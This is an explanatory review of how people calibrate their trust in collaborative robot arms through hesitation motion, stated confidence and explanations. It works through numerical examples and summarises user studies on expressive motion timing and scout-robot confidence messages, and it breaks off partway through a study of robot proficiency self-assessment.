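# How people calibrate their trust in collaborative robots from hesitation, confidence signals and explanations

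## What trust calibration means when people work beside a robot

A collaborative robot is built to share a workspace or a task with people. It is often a single arm with no face or voice. People who work beside one must repeatedly judge whether to rely on it, and trust calibration is the match between their trust and what the robot can do. The idea comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and it now extends to robots that display confidence levels and explain their actions.

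At an assembly bench, a robot arm moves over a tray, stops for a second above a metal bracket, then picks it up and holds it out to a worker. The worker must decide whether to take the bracket, wait to see if the arm adjusts its grip, or step in and fetch it by hand. The stop looks the same to the worker whether the arm's vision system could not tell two brackets apart, its path planner was still computing, or a safety sensor had picked up the worker's elbow.

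### Trust, reliance and compliance

The usual definition of trust, from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), is the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Many studies of robots have adopted it, according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021). The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because a worker who could foresee every movement of the robot's arm, or who had nothing to lose from a dropped bracket, would have no need to trust the robot.

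Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the person does, whether that means leaving a task to the robot or acting on its advice. The two do not always match. Lee and See describe operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence can also affect reliance, so a skilled fitter may well fetch a bracket by hand and still think highly of the robot arm. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) describes research in which people used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, although later work with a more automated system did not find the same.

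Compliance is a narrower measure, the share of a robot's recommendations that a person follows. Experimenters calculate it by counting the decisions that match the robot's, as Sanneman and Shah (2020) explain in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*. A person who follows every recommendation scores 100%, even if some of them are wrong.

People overtrust a robot when they trust it more than its performance warrants, and undertrust it when they trust it less. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, describe both as a mismatch between the robot's actual chance of completing a task and the person's estimate of that chance. Lee and See, who call undertrust "distrust", give an example of each from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its navigation system and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and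 the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automated controllers, so they rejected them and lost much of their potential benefit. Among people working beside a robot, undertrust can take the form of redundant checking, according to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026).

Raising trust helps people who trust a robot too little but makes matters worse for those who already trust it too much, so it is not a goal in itself. Sanneman and Shah make this point against designers of explainable robots who count a rise in trust as success.

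### One robot, two workers

These definitions leave open whether trust should match the robot's average success rate over months of work or its chance of success on each task. Lee and See say trust has "high temporal specificity" when it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. Sanneman and Shah similarly distinguish between global and local calibration. Their example is a semi-autonomous vehicle trained mostly on highways, for which a single overall level of trust would be too low on the highway and too high on city streets.

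The two senses can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a robot arm would succeed at 80 of 100 tasks. Before each task, a worker either leaves it to the arm or does it by hand, and the worker always succeeds. Ana knows the 80% figure and leaves 80 randomly chosen tasks to the arm. Ben also leaves it 80 tasks, but they are exactly the 80 it would get right.

On average, the arm fails at 16 of the 80 tasks Ana leaves to it and would have succeeded at 16 of the 20 she does herself. She therefore makes 32 errors, half of them misplaced reliance and half needless intervention, while Ben makes none.

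| What the worker does | Left to the robot, which fails | Done by hand, though the robot would have succeeded | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: leaves a random 80 tasks to the robot | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Ben: leaves the right 80 to the robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves all 100 to the robot | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Does all 100 by hand | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Ana's trust matches the robot's average reliability exactly, yet she makes more errors than a colleague who never checks anything. Which policy is best depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a failure by the robot is more than four times as bad as a needless intervention, the best policy is to do everything by hand; below that ratio, it is to leave everything to the robot. Mixing the two at random never beats the better one. Knowing the average therefore helps a worker decide whether to use the arm for a job at all, but doing better than that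 requires discrimination, which means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this difference in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from relying too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from relying in the wrong cases, given how often the person relies.

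Ana and Ben have the same reliance level. If the bench offered enough clues to pick out Ben's 80 tasks, Ana's whole shortfall is discrimination loss. If it offered no clues, and both kinds of error were equally serious, the ideal worker would leave all 100 tasks to the arm, and Ana's mistake was relying on it too seldom. The same behaviour can therefore be a different mistake depending on the clues available.

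Both workers comply 80% of the time, so a count of compliance misses the difference between them. Such counts are still common. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by how often a user follows the machine's predictions. A questionnaire about the workers' overall trust in the arm could miss the difference too.

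### What makes a signal worth heeding

Ben needs evidence to judge how much to trust a robot, and the robot can provide it in three main ways. Hesitation is visible pausing, slowing or retreating during an action, or a pause in speech, whether or not a designer planned it. Stated confidence is a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". An explanation is the robot's account of what it sensed, why it acted or why it failed. "Confidence signal" is a wider term for anything that shows how sure the robot is, including a light, a gesture or the way it moves.

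Some signals help people judge only how well a robot performs on average. Sanneman and Shah imagine a factory robot that announces that it can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense a person in its workspace, or that it places 90% of items correctly. Both announcements would be useful to a new colleague, but the 90% figure is the same before every task, so the colleague cannot use it to predict which bracket the arm will drop.

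A signal that varies from task to task is useful only if it also predicts whether the robot will succeed or fail. How well it does this is called signal validity. Suppose the arm from the example pauses before 20 of its 100 tasks, and a worker does those 20 by hand. If 15 of the pauses come before tasks that the arm would fail, the worker misses five failures and intervenes needlessly five times. That makes 10 errors, half as many as with blind reliance. If the pauses come from a slow path planner and are unrelated to the outcome, only about four of them fall on failures. The worker then makes about 32 errors, as many as Ana, compared with 20 if the worker had ignored the pauses and always relied on the arm.

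Engineers also use "calibration" to describe the robot's own confidence, as distinct from the worker's trust. A robot is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this in simulation on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. With one such model, OpenVLA, the match between confidence and outcome improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. They attribute the late decline to the confidence measure, which is the probability the model assigns to its next movement and can stay high after the task can no longer succeed.

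Even perfect calibration of this kind is not enough. A robot that succeeds in 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% before every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help Ana tell which tasks will fail. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) therefore measured how well OpenVLA's confidence separated failures from successes. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model's original confidence scored 0.45. After Godwin retrained the model on its own successes and failures, its confidence scored 0.73, while its success rate fell from 58% to 55%. This is one model on one set of simulated tasks, but it is a warning to anyone who plans to display a robot's internal confidence, because the original confidence would not have helped a worker predict which tasks would fail.

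The two calibrations can fail separately. A worker who has learned that a robot arm's confidence figures are too high can discount them and trust the arm the right amount. Another worker may trust a robot too much or too little, even though its figures are accurate, because they never look at the display.

### What changes when the adviser has a body

Much of the reasoning so far would apply equally to a program that gives advice on a screen. A robot differs from such a program in two relevant ways, and one is that its body is always in view. The program's designers choose whether it shows doubt, but a robot arm has to move to do its work, and the people beside it read its speed and pauses whether or not a designer meant them as signals. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* that a robot which carries out every action with the same motion profile may look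 surer and more capable than its perception warrants. Smooth, uniform movement is therefore also a confidence signal, but it has no validity because it does not change with the robot's certainty.

The other difference is that a robot's errors can injure people. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims and classed about three quarters of them as involving robotic arms in collaborative applications, a broad category that included assembly, material handling and welding. Some 85% were medical-only claims, with at most seven days off work. US federal reports of severe injuries include more serious cases. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) used these reports to count 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly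 finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The Ohio claims include back strains from lifting robot parts as well as blows from moving arms, so they do not show how often misjudged trust led to an injury. They do show why the two columns of errors in the table are seldom equally serious. Taking a bracket by hand for no reason wastes a few seconds, whereas a worker who reaches towards an arm that is about to move wrongly may lose a finger.

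The international standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, addresses physical safety by setting limits on a robot's speed, its distance from people and the force of any contact. Bector and colleagues note that it has no rule on how a robot should communicate its intent or confidence to the people beside it. The gap is narrow, since ISO (2025) does include clauses on status indication and warning devices. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because it holds that only an application can be collaborative. The same arm may be safe to stand beside when it carries tissue boxes but unsafe when it carries hot bolts.

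Manufacturers have no common rule for signals, so each invents its own, and a worker who has learned what a pause means on one robot arm may have to learn it again on the next. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) calls for shared signals to show what a robot can and cannot do, standardised like traffic signals, so that people don't have to start again with every new machine.

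### Four views on whether signals help

Researchers disagree about how much these signals can help people judge a robot. Some argue that a robot should show uncertainty through its motion, because people already watch it move and can notice the signal without looking away from their work. Others would have the robot state its confidence and what it sensed, since a number or a sentence can be more specific than a pause. More sceptical researchers think signals sway people more than they inform them, raising or lowering trust whether or not the robot deserves it. Still others hold that people judge a robot by whether it succeeds, and that its signals make little difference by comparison.

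## The view that a robot's motion should show its uncertainty

The case for showing uncertainty through motion starts from the fact that people interpret a robot's movements anyway. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper combined five studies of mobile robots at a large warehouse and found that workers paid most attention to how the robots moved. Settings that engineers choose for safety also change how people see a robot. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm two top speeds and two distances to keep from a person, then had non-experts rate the resulting behaviours on scales such as "confident" to "hesitant". The behaviour significantly affected how socially acceptable people found the robot.

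The designer can therefore decide only whether the confidence people infer from a robot's motion is accurate, and an arm that moves the same way whether its confidence is high or low misleads them.

There is also a practical argument for using motion. Bector and colleagues point out that people have to look at a displayed confidence score and understand the statistics, which is hard when a physical task already takes up their attention.

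### Hesitation copied from people

When two people reach for the same object, one of them often stops partway and draws back. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, recorded these hesitations and ordinary reaches, and reproduced both on a six-joint robot arm. They showed recordings of the people and the arm to 86 survey respondents, who could recognise the hesitations in both. People can therefore see hesitation in the path and timing of a reach, even without a face or a human hand.

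Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, condensed the recordings into an acceleration profile, a template for how a reach speeds up, slows and reverses. A robot arm can follow this profile in real time when a person's hand gets in the way. People recognised the motion as hesitation, both when they watched the arm and when they shared a task with it. But Moon found no significant difference between this motion and the abrupt stops that industrial robots usually make to avoid a collision, either in how people perceived the robot or in how well the team performed.

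A later design, the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, adjusts the arm's path to what the person does instead of playing back a fixed gesture, so the two can negotiate who goes first. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) compared it with a robot that simply stopped and reported positive results in *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*. According to Moon, in *Negotiating with robots* (2017), such exchanges can resolve conflicts faster and significantly improve the outcome of the shared task without putting the user at risk.

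These are live experiments with a measured gain, which is rare in this line of work. But the arm in them signals that it is ready to give way. Its uncertainty is about who should take an object first, not about which object to take. A worker who learned from such a robot that a pause means the worker can go first might reach into the tray when another arm pauses because its camera has lost track of the bracket.

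### Motion that follows the robot's own confidence

A robot's motion can show doubt about the task itself only if it depends on something the robot computes. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, linked motion to computed confidence in a simple machine that follows spoken German instructions to move puzzle pieces with an electromagnet. Much of the machine's uncertainty came from its speech recogniser, which got about one word in five wrong, and its vision software, which often confused green pieces with blue ones. As each word arrived, the software estimated the probability that the speaker meant each piece, and it used the gap between the two highest probabilities as its confidence.

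Hough and Schlangen then compared two ways of moving. In the first, the arm's speed was proportional to its confidence, and it waited above the piece for 3 × (1 − confidence) seconds before acting. A confidence of 0.9 gave a wait of 0.3 seconds, and a confidence of 0.2 gave 2.4 seconds. In the second, the arm always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds, so it showed doubt only by changing course when the speaker corrected it.

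Eleven observers watched videos of both and rated the robot's confidence after each piece. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the robot's internal confidence when its motion varied, and at 0.40 when it did not. The observers apparently noticed degrees of doubt, not just its presence.

Hough and Schlangen call this conclusion tentative, because the sample was small and nobody interacted with the robot directly. The statistics are weaker than they look, because they treat 88 ratings by 11 people as independent. The observers were also partly judging how much time had passed when the robot was about to place a piece, because its confidence then depended only on the time since its last action. It stayed at 1 for four seconds and then fell to 0.05 by the tenth.

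The experiment also compared the ratings with the robot's confidence, not with whether the robot had chosen the right piece. An arm could convey its confidence perfectly and still mislead people if that confidence does not predict success, as Godwin found with OpenVLA's original confidence.

The same approach can be used by a robot that gives advice. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) describes a robot that turns slowly and hesitantly towards a person before it offers advice with low confidence. The experiments were promising, and an advantage of the design is that the person sees the warning before hearing the advice and can allow for the robot's uncertainty.

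### What a pause does to an observer

Hough and Schlangen's robot changed its speed and waiting time together. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, separated such effects. Their robot arm carried a cup from a table to a handover point, always along the same path, and only the timing differed.

Zhou and colleagues began with an exploratory study of 20 ways to time a robot's motion, which combined two overall speeds, five patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and the presence or absence of a full stop. They recruited 61 people online, showed each of them eight of the timings, and asked them to describe the robot in their own words so that a questionnaire's wording would not influence the answers. The largest group of words described caution or hesitation. It included both "deliberate," which suggests a robot that is unsure but able, and "hesitant,"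 which suggests one that is neither sure nor able. The researchers therefore measured confidence and competence separately from then on.

In the next experiment, 40 people used seven-point scales to rate a slow and a fast version of the movement, each with and without a pause. Each F value below is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the remaining variation in the ratings, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real effect.

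| Rating | Effect of a pause | Effect of moving faster |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Lower (F = 65.81) | No significant effect |
| Confidence | Lower (F = 45.60) | Higher (F = 10.79) |
| Naturalness of the motion | Lower (F = 68.01) | No significant effect |
| Disposition (negative to positive) | More negative (F = 24.08) | No significant effect |
| Weight of the cup | No significant effect | Lighter (F = 19.97) |

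Participants commented that a pausing arm seemed to be planning, or trying to locate something. This supports the idea that a pause can show doubt, but the first row shows that people also thought the arm less competent. That lower opinion is useful if the arm is about to fail. If the arm pauses and then succeeds, the pause has lowered the worker's opinion of it without any benefit. The last row shows that people will draw conclusions from timing even when it carries no information. They inferred a cup's weight from the robot's speed, although the robot had no need to move differently with a heavier cup.

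In another 40-person experiment, the more times an arm changed speed during a movement, the less confident and competent it seemed. But an arm that started fast and then slowed got the best ratings of any pattern on every scale except weight, and participants often explained that it was slowing down to hand over the object smoothly. Slowing is therefore an unreliable way to show doubt. If a designer makes an arm slow down near a bracket when it is unsure, workers may instead credit it with being careful.

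A robot that speeds up to show confidence could also alarm the person it is supposed to reassure. Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people work with a robot arm in virtual reality and found that ratings of surprise and fear rose with the arm's speed, from very low levels at the slowest setting.

### A model of the observer

Why should a pause look like doubt at all? Zhou and colleagues proposed that people treat a robot's timing as a choice and reason backwards to what would explain it. In their model, the observer assumes that the robot gathers information as it moves and that its timing strikes a balance between finishing quickly and being sure at the end. The observer expects the robot to keep this cost low:

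cost = k × duration + 1 / final precision

Precision is the inverse of the variance of the robot's estimate, so higher precision means less uncertainty. The constant k sets the weight given to time. Final precision is the initial precision plus what the robot gains from observations on the way.

In a first version of the model, the robot made equally good observations at any speed. This explained why slow arms look less confident, since they take longer to gather more information, but not the effect of pausing, because movements with a pause lasted exactly as long as those without one. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the model so that observations improve as the arm slows and are best when it stands still. In the revised model, a pause adds information without adding time, which helps an unsure robot more than a sure one.

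The observer assumes that the robot tends to choose timings with a lower cost, but not always the lowest. The probability of a timing is proportional to e^(−λ × cost), where a higher λ means a stronger preference for lower cost. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about how sure the robot was at the start.

As an invented example, suppose an arm can make a movement with or without a pause, and both ways take equally long. It gathers information worth 1.0 with the pause and 0.1 without it. Its initial precision is either 1 (sure) or 0.5 (unsure), the observer thinks the two equally likely, and λ is 1. Because duration is equal, it drops out, leaving only 1 divided by the final precision.

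| | Sure robot | Unsure robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without a pause | 1 / 1.1 = 0.91 | 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 |
| Cost with a pause | 1 / 2.0 = 0.50 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 |
| Probability of moving without a pause | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Probability of pausing | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The probabilities come from the costs. For the sure robot, e^(−0.91) is 0.40 and e^(−0.50) is 0.61, so it moves without a pause with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.61), or about 0.40. An observer who sees no pause then assigns a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.27), or about 0.60, to the robot being sure. An observer who sees a pause assigns a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.73), or about 0.45.

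The pause lowers the observer's belief that the robot is sure from 0.50 to 0.45, while uninterrupted motion raises it to 0.60. The pause is weak evidence of doubt because both the sure and the unsure robot benefit from pausing in this example. Uninterrupted motion is stronger evidence because only a robot that is already sure loses little by not pausing. For a stricter observer, with λ at 5, the probability that the robot is sure would be 0.94 after smooth motion and 0.47 after a pause. Such an observer draws the firmest conclusion from an arm that never stops, which is the complaint against uniform motion.

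Zhou and colleagues fitted the model to people's average confidence ratings in eight conditions, trying ten values for each of its three adjustable constants. The best fit had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings. The same procedure on random data gave an average correlation of 0.3, so the model's flexibility does not explain the whole fit. However, the eight averages came from the experiments that inspired the model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it needs testing on new timings, robots and tasks, and that the timings a robot optimizes with it may not prove useful.

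The observer's reasoning is also correct only if the robot times its movements according to its certainty. Most robots do not, because motion planners usually work out the path and leave the timing to the controller. With an arm like that, the observer in the example should stay at 0.50 whatever the arm does, rather than move to 0.60 or 0.45.

Advocates of expressive motion can answer that this is why timing should depend on certainty. With the model, a robot can search for the timing that makes an observer most likely to believe it is unsure. But the same search would also find the timing that makes an unsure robot look sure, and a manufacturer whose customers dislike hesitant machines would have a motive to use it that way.

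### Curiosity, hesitation and fear

A single scale from sure to unsure leaves out differences that may matter to the person at the bench. An arm that is still examining a part may need only a few more seconds, while one that cannot decide may need help. Bector and colleagues tried to show such differences with two dimensions, each running from −1 to 1. Commitment is how far the arm's motion takes it towards or away from its goal. Vigilance is how much of its motion goes into looking around and checking. They based both on the Laban Effort factors, which come from a system for describing the quality of human movement.

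The two dimensions, commitment and vigilance, can be measured from the gripper's velocity at any moment. The component along the line to the target expresses commitment, because it changes only the gripper's distance from the target. The component at right angles to that line expresses vigilance, because it changes only the angle from which a camera on the wrist sees the target.

This gives four basic movements: approach, retreat, pause, and probe, in which the gripper swings around the target at a constant distance. Bector and colleagues add a twitch, in which the arm tilts or shivers while the gripper stays in place. Eleven measurable descriptors, such as the number of pauses and the length of a retreat, set how strongly the arm performs each movement.

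In an online study, 55 people watched four animations of an arm moving towards an object. They described each one in their own words, then chose from six options: the four states the animations were meant to convey, "none" and "other".

| Intended state | Commitment and vigilance in its pure form | What the arm did | People who chose it (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 and −1 | One pause, no retreat | 47 |
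| Curious | 1 and 1 | Two pauses, with 20° swings to the side | 29 |
| Hesitant | About 0 and 0 | Five pauses, three slow retreats of 5 cm, gentler approach | 34 |
| Fearful | −1 and 1 | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat of 6 cm, a slight shiver | 38 |

The most common answer for each animation was the intended state, but people were much better at recognising confidence than at telling the kinds of uncertainty apart. Thirteen thought the curious arm was hesitant, and 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful. Bector and colleagues note that the states in each confused pair share features, such as repeated pauses. They also acknowledge that people saw all four animations together and could have assigned some labels by elimination, so guessing would have been right more than one time in six.

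Nearly a quarter of these viewers confused curiosity with hesitation. A worker who makes the same mistake may needlessly take over from an arm that was about to resolve the problem itself.

In the second part of the study, people compared pairs of animations that differed in a single descriptor and chose the one that showed the intended state more intensely. Thirteen of the 20 comparisons produced a significant preference. In the most lopsided, 54 people judged an arm that retreated five times to be more hesitant than one that retreated once, and one person disagreed. People judged a faster approach more confident by 49 to one, and a shorter pause more confident by 46 to two. Longer pauses made the hesitant arm look more hesitant and the fearful arm more fearful, but had no clear effect on curiosity. This suggests that the length of a pause can show how strong a robot's doubt is, but not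 what kind of doubt it is.

Where people had no preference, the feature may be a weak signal on its own, or the two values may have been too close to tell apart. The study does not show which explanation is right. More importantly, Bector and colleagues set all the values by hand. Their model does not yet use the current uncertainty in the camera data to calculate how an arm should move, so the study shows that people can read these movements, but not that a robot can make them match its actual uncertainty.

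Other researchers are collecting movements that robots could learn from. In *Dance2Hesitate* (Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues, 2026), 11 dancers guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The 66 recordings in the dataset share a starting position and a target, so they differ mainly in the manner of moving. The work includes no test of how observers interpret the motion. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues warn that a pause that suggests caution in one setting may look like a malfunction in another.

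### Showing why the robot cannot go on

A robot sometimes fails for a physical reason, such as a cup that is too heavy or a cabinet that is locked. If its arm grips the cup and then stops, people are unsure what it was trying to do or why it stopped. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, devised a way for the robot to show both through motion. Its gripper stays where the task failed, while the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction the gripper would have taken. With a heavy cup, the gripper stays on the cup and the elbow rises, much as a person's would when straining to lift a suitcase.

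A computer can generate these "attempts" for many tasks by searching for the smoothest motion in which the rest of the body best imitates the gripper's missing movement. The choice of what to imitate mattered. When Kwon and colleagues had the robot copy the joint positions of a successful lift, its elbow went down instead of up. When they had each part of the arm copy its own movement in a successful push, the robot swung to the left, which did not look like pushing.

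Earlier robots had signalled failure by repeating the action that failed. In a user study with videos of a simulated robot, the attempts were significantly better than repetition at showing people what the robot was trying to do and why it failed. They also gave people a better overall impression of the robot and made them more willing to work with it again.

Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understand one failure would predict others more accurately. For example, someone who has watched a robot arm strain to lift a full cup has reason to expect it to fail with a full bucket. People's greater willingness to collaborate with the robot does not show that their predictions improved.

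The method also covers only part of the problem because, as Bector and colleagues point out, a robot may be physically capable of a task and still be unsure about what it sees. For example, an arm that cannot tell two brackets apart cannot show that uncertainty by acting out a failed lift.

### Recognising doubt and acting on it

The main objection to this view is that its evidence is about whether people recognize a robot's state, whereas trust calibration depends on what they then believe and do. In the studies by Hough and Schlangen, Zhou and colleagues, and Bector and colleagues, observers named or rated a robot's apparent state. They did not have to decide whether to leave a task to the robot, and they had nothing to lose from a wrong decision.

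A worker can recognise a robot's hesitation without acting on it. The arm that pauses before 20 of its 100 tasks would fail 15 of those 20. A worker who takes over at each pause ends up with 10 errors. One who recognises every pause as doubt but lets the arm carry on, perhaps out of politeness or because the line is running late, ends up with 20, the same as someone who never noticed the pauses. The first two workers would both get a perfect score in a recognition study.

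Advocates can reasonably reply that people must recognise a signal before they can act on it. There is also some evidence that these signals change what people expect of a robot. Bector and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which observers associated hesitant arm movements with a lower chance of success. They also describe an earlier study by van den Brule and colleagues, in which gestures that warned of poor performance gave people more appropriate expectations. Expectations of success are closer to trust than a label such as "hesitant" is. However, Moon found in 2012 that people working with a real arm recognised its hesitation, but the team did no better than with abrupt stops.

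Part of the difficulty is that a worker can see that a robot is uncertain without knowing how to respond. When an arm stops above a bracket, the worker should take the bracket by hand if the robot cannot identify which part to pick, wait if it is still searching, and move away if it has stopped to avoid the worker's elbow. More expressive motion can make the stop easier to notice and show how uncertain the robot is, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps people choose among those responses.

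## The view that a robot should state its confidence and what it sensed

The main argument for robots that state their confidence and what they sensed is that words can identify a problem that a gesture would only signal. If an arm stops and the robot says "I can't tell these two brackets apart," the worker knows to pick one out by hand. If it says "Your elbow is in my path," the worker knows to move.

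A percentage does not identify the cause, but it lets a worker decide in advance to check every part for which the robot reports less than 75% confidence. Such a rule is hard to set for how hesitant a movement looks. The worker can also compare the percentages with the results. If the arm drops half the parts for which it reported 90% confidence, its figures are too high.

### A scout robot that explains its advice

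Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested both kinds of message with a simulated scout robot. Online participants searched a foreign town with the robot in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off, so participants lost time if they wore it because they doubted a correct "safe" verdict. If they trusted a mistaken one and went in without the gear, they died and the team had to search the whole town again, which could make the mission fail.

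The robot cannot directly observe whether a building is dangerous, so it estimates the probability of each hidden danger, such as gunmen or toxic chemicals, and updates these estimates with readings from a camera, a microphone and a weapons sensor. It then weighs the risk of injury to its teammate against the time protective gear would take, and gives the advice with the best expected result. This kind of model is a partially observable Markov decision process.

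Every part of such a model is explicit, so a program can use templates to turn each part into a sentence. Wang and colleagues wrote templates for the robot's verdict, its confidence ("I am 67% confident about this assessment"), its sensor readings, the error rates of its sensors, the chance of injury and the goals it was trading off. They drew on research into how people understand risk. In one study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words to numbers.

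An invented example shows how a robot's stated confidence can warn of a mistake. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that a building is safe. In its model, the camera is wrong one time in ten and the microphone one time in four. If the camera shows nobody and the microphone picks up a friendly conversation, the odds of safety are 9 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is 96% confidence. If the camera shows nobody but the microphone picks up hostile talk, the odds are 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1, which is 75%. The robot declares the building safe in both cases. But if the camera is broken and misses gunmen inside, the microphone will usually pick up hostile talk, and the lower confidence gives the teammate a reason to put on protective gear.

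Wang and colleagues compared a robot that was always right with one whose faulty camera missed gunmen. The
faulty robot sometimes declared a dangerous building safe, and about one in six of its recommendations was wrong. Each robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence percentage, or with a report of what each sensor had detected. Each participant worked with only one of the six combinations. The analysis covered 140 people, with 18 to 31 in each group.

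In the table, trust in the robot's ability and felt understanding of its decisions are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The other columns are percentages.

| Robot and message | Trust | Felt understanding | Compliance | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, verdict only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 52.2 |
| Faulty, with confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6 | 91.9 | 97.1 |
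| Faulty, with observations | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 93.7 |
| Always right, verdict only | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 77.4 |
| Always right, with confidence | 6.18 | 5.53 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 94.7 |
| Always right, with observations | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 91.7 |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of message significantly improved every measure except compliance. The gain in correct decisions matters most, because higher trust alone could not have produced it. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only the verdict scored below that, and people who also heard the robot's confidence scored above it, so the second group must have rejected some wrong advice. The averages also imply that this group followed a smaller share of the wrong recommendations than people who heard only the verdict.

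Stating confidence and stating observations worked about equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who heard percentages may have adopted a rule such as "ignore anything below 75%", while people who heard that the camera had detected no threat but the microphone had picked up unfriendly talk may have put on the gear whatever the robot concluded.

Neither message made a significant difference with the robot that was always right. People made the correct decision 87.8% of the time with confidence messages and 93.4% without them. That difference may be chance, but people may also have doubted good advice because the robot gave confidence figures, such as 78%, that were lower than its real success rate.

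### Equal trust in a faulty robot and a perfect one

The table shows that, with confidence messages, people trusted the faulty robot (6.15) about as much as the perfect one (6.18). The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so if trust should match a robot's overall ability, the messages seem to have made people trust it too much.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like a problem, but reply that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the messages made it more useful. They contrast this with an older experiment in which people heard before they started why an automated system might fail. Unlike the scout's messages, that explanation didn't help people decide when to doubt the system, so it worked more like an excuse.

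The other columns support this reply. With confidence messages, people made correct decisions about as often with the faulty robot as with the perfect one. Rating the two robots equally was therefore fair if people were judging how much each one helped, but it overrated the faulty robot if they were judging how often its verdicts were right. The questionnaire asked about ability in general, so either reading is possible.

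Which reading is right would matter as soon as the messages stopped. If a factory muted its robots because the hall was too noisy, a worker who thinks "this robot warns me when it is unsure" would know to be more careful, but a worker who has simply come to think well of the robot would keep accepting its verdicts, one in six of which would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues also worried that people might overestimate how well they understood the robot. People who heard only a percentage felt that they understood the faulty robot's decisions almost as well as people who heard the sensor readings did, although a percentage gives no information about how the robot reached a decision. Those who heard only the percentage could tell when to be careful, but they could not have worked out that the camera was broken, so they could not have reported or repaired it. Similarly, a worker at a bench can use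 a low confidence figure to decide whether to pick up a bracket or leave it to the robot, but not to find out that the camera lens needs cleaning.

The ratings also show only that people felt they understood. For later work, Wang and colleagues proposed the better test of making people choose between body armour and a chemical suit, because choosing well requires knowing which danger the robot may have missed.

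### Confidence reports in other tasks

A robot can also assess a whole task before starting it. In Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), 155 people guided a simulated vehicle across a grid. Craters ended the task, and patches of debris threw the vehicle off course when it drove itself. Participants could switch at any time between steering by hand and letting the vehicle drive. They lost five points for a failure, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand, so it was better to let the vehicle drive whenever it could do so successfully.

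Before a task, the robot ran 100 simulations of its own drive, compared the good outcomes with the bad ones and converted the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Some participants saw these reports, while others saw labels the software picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

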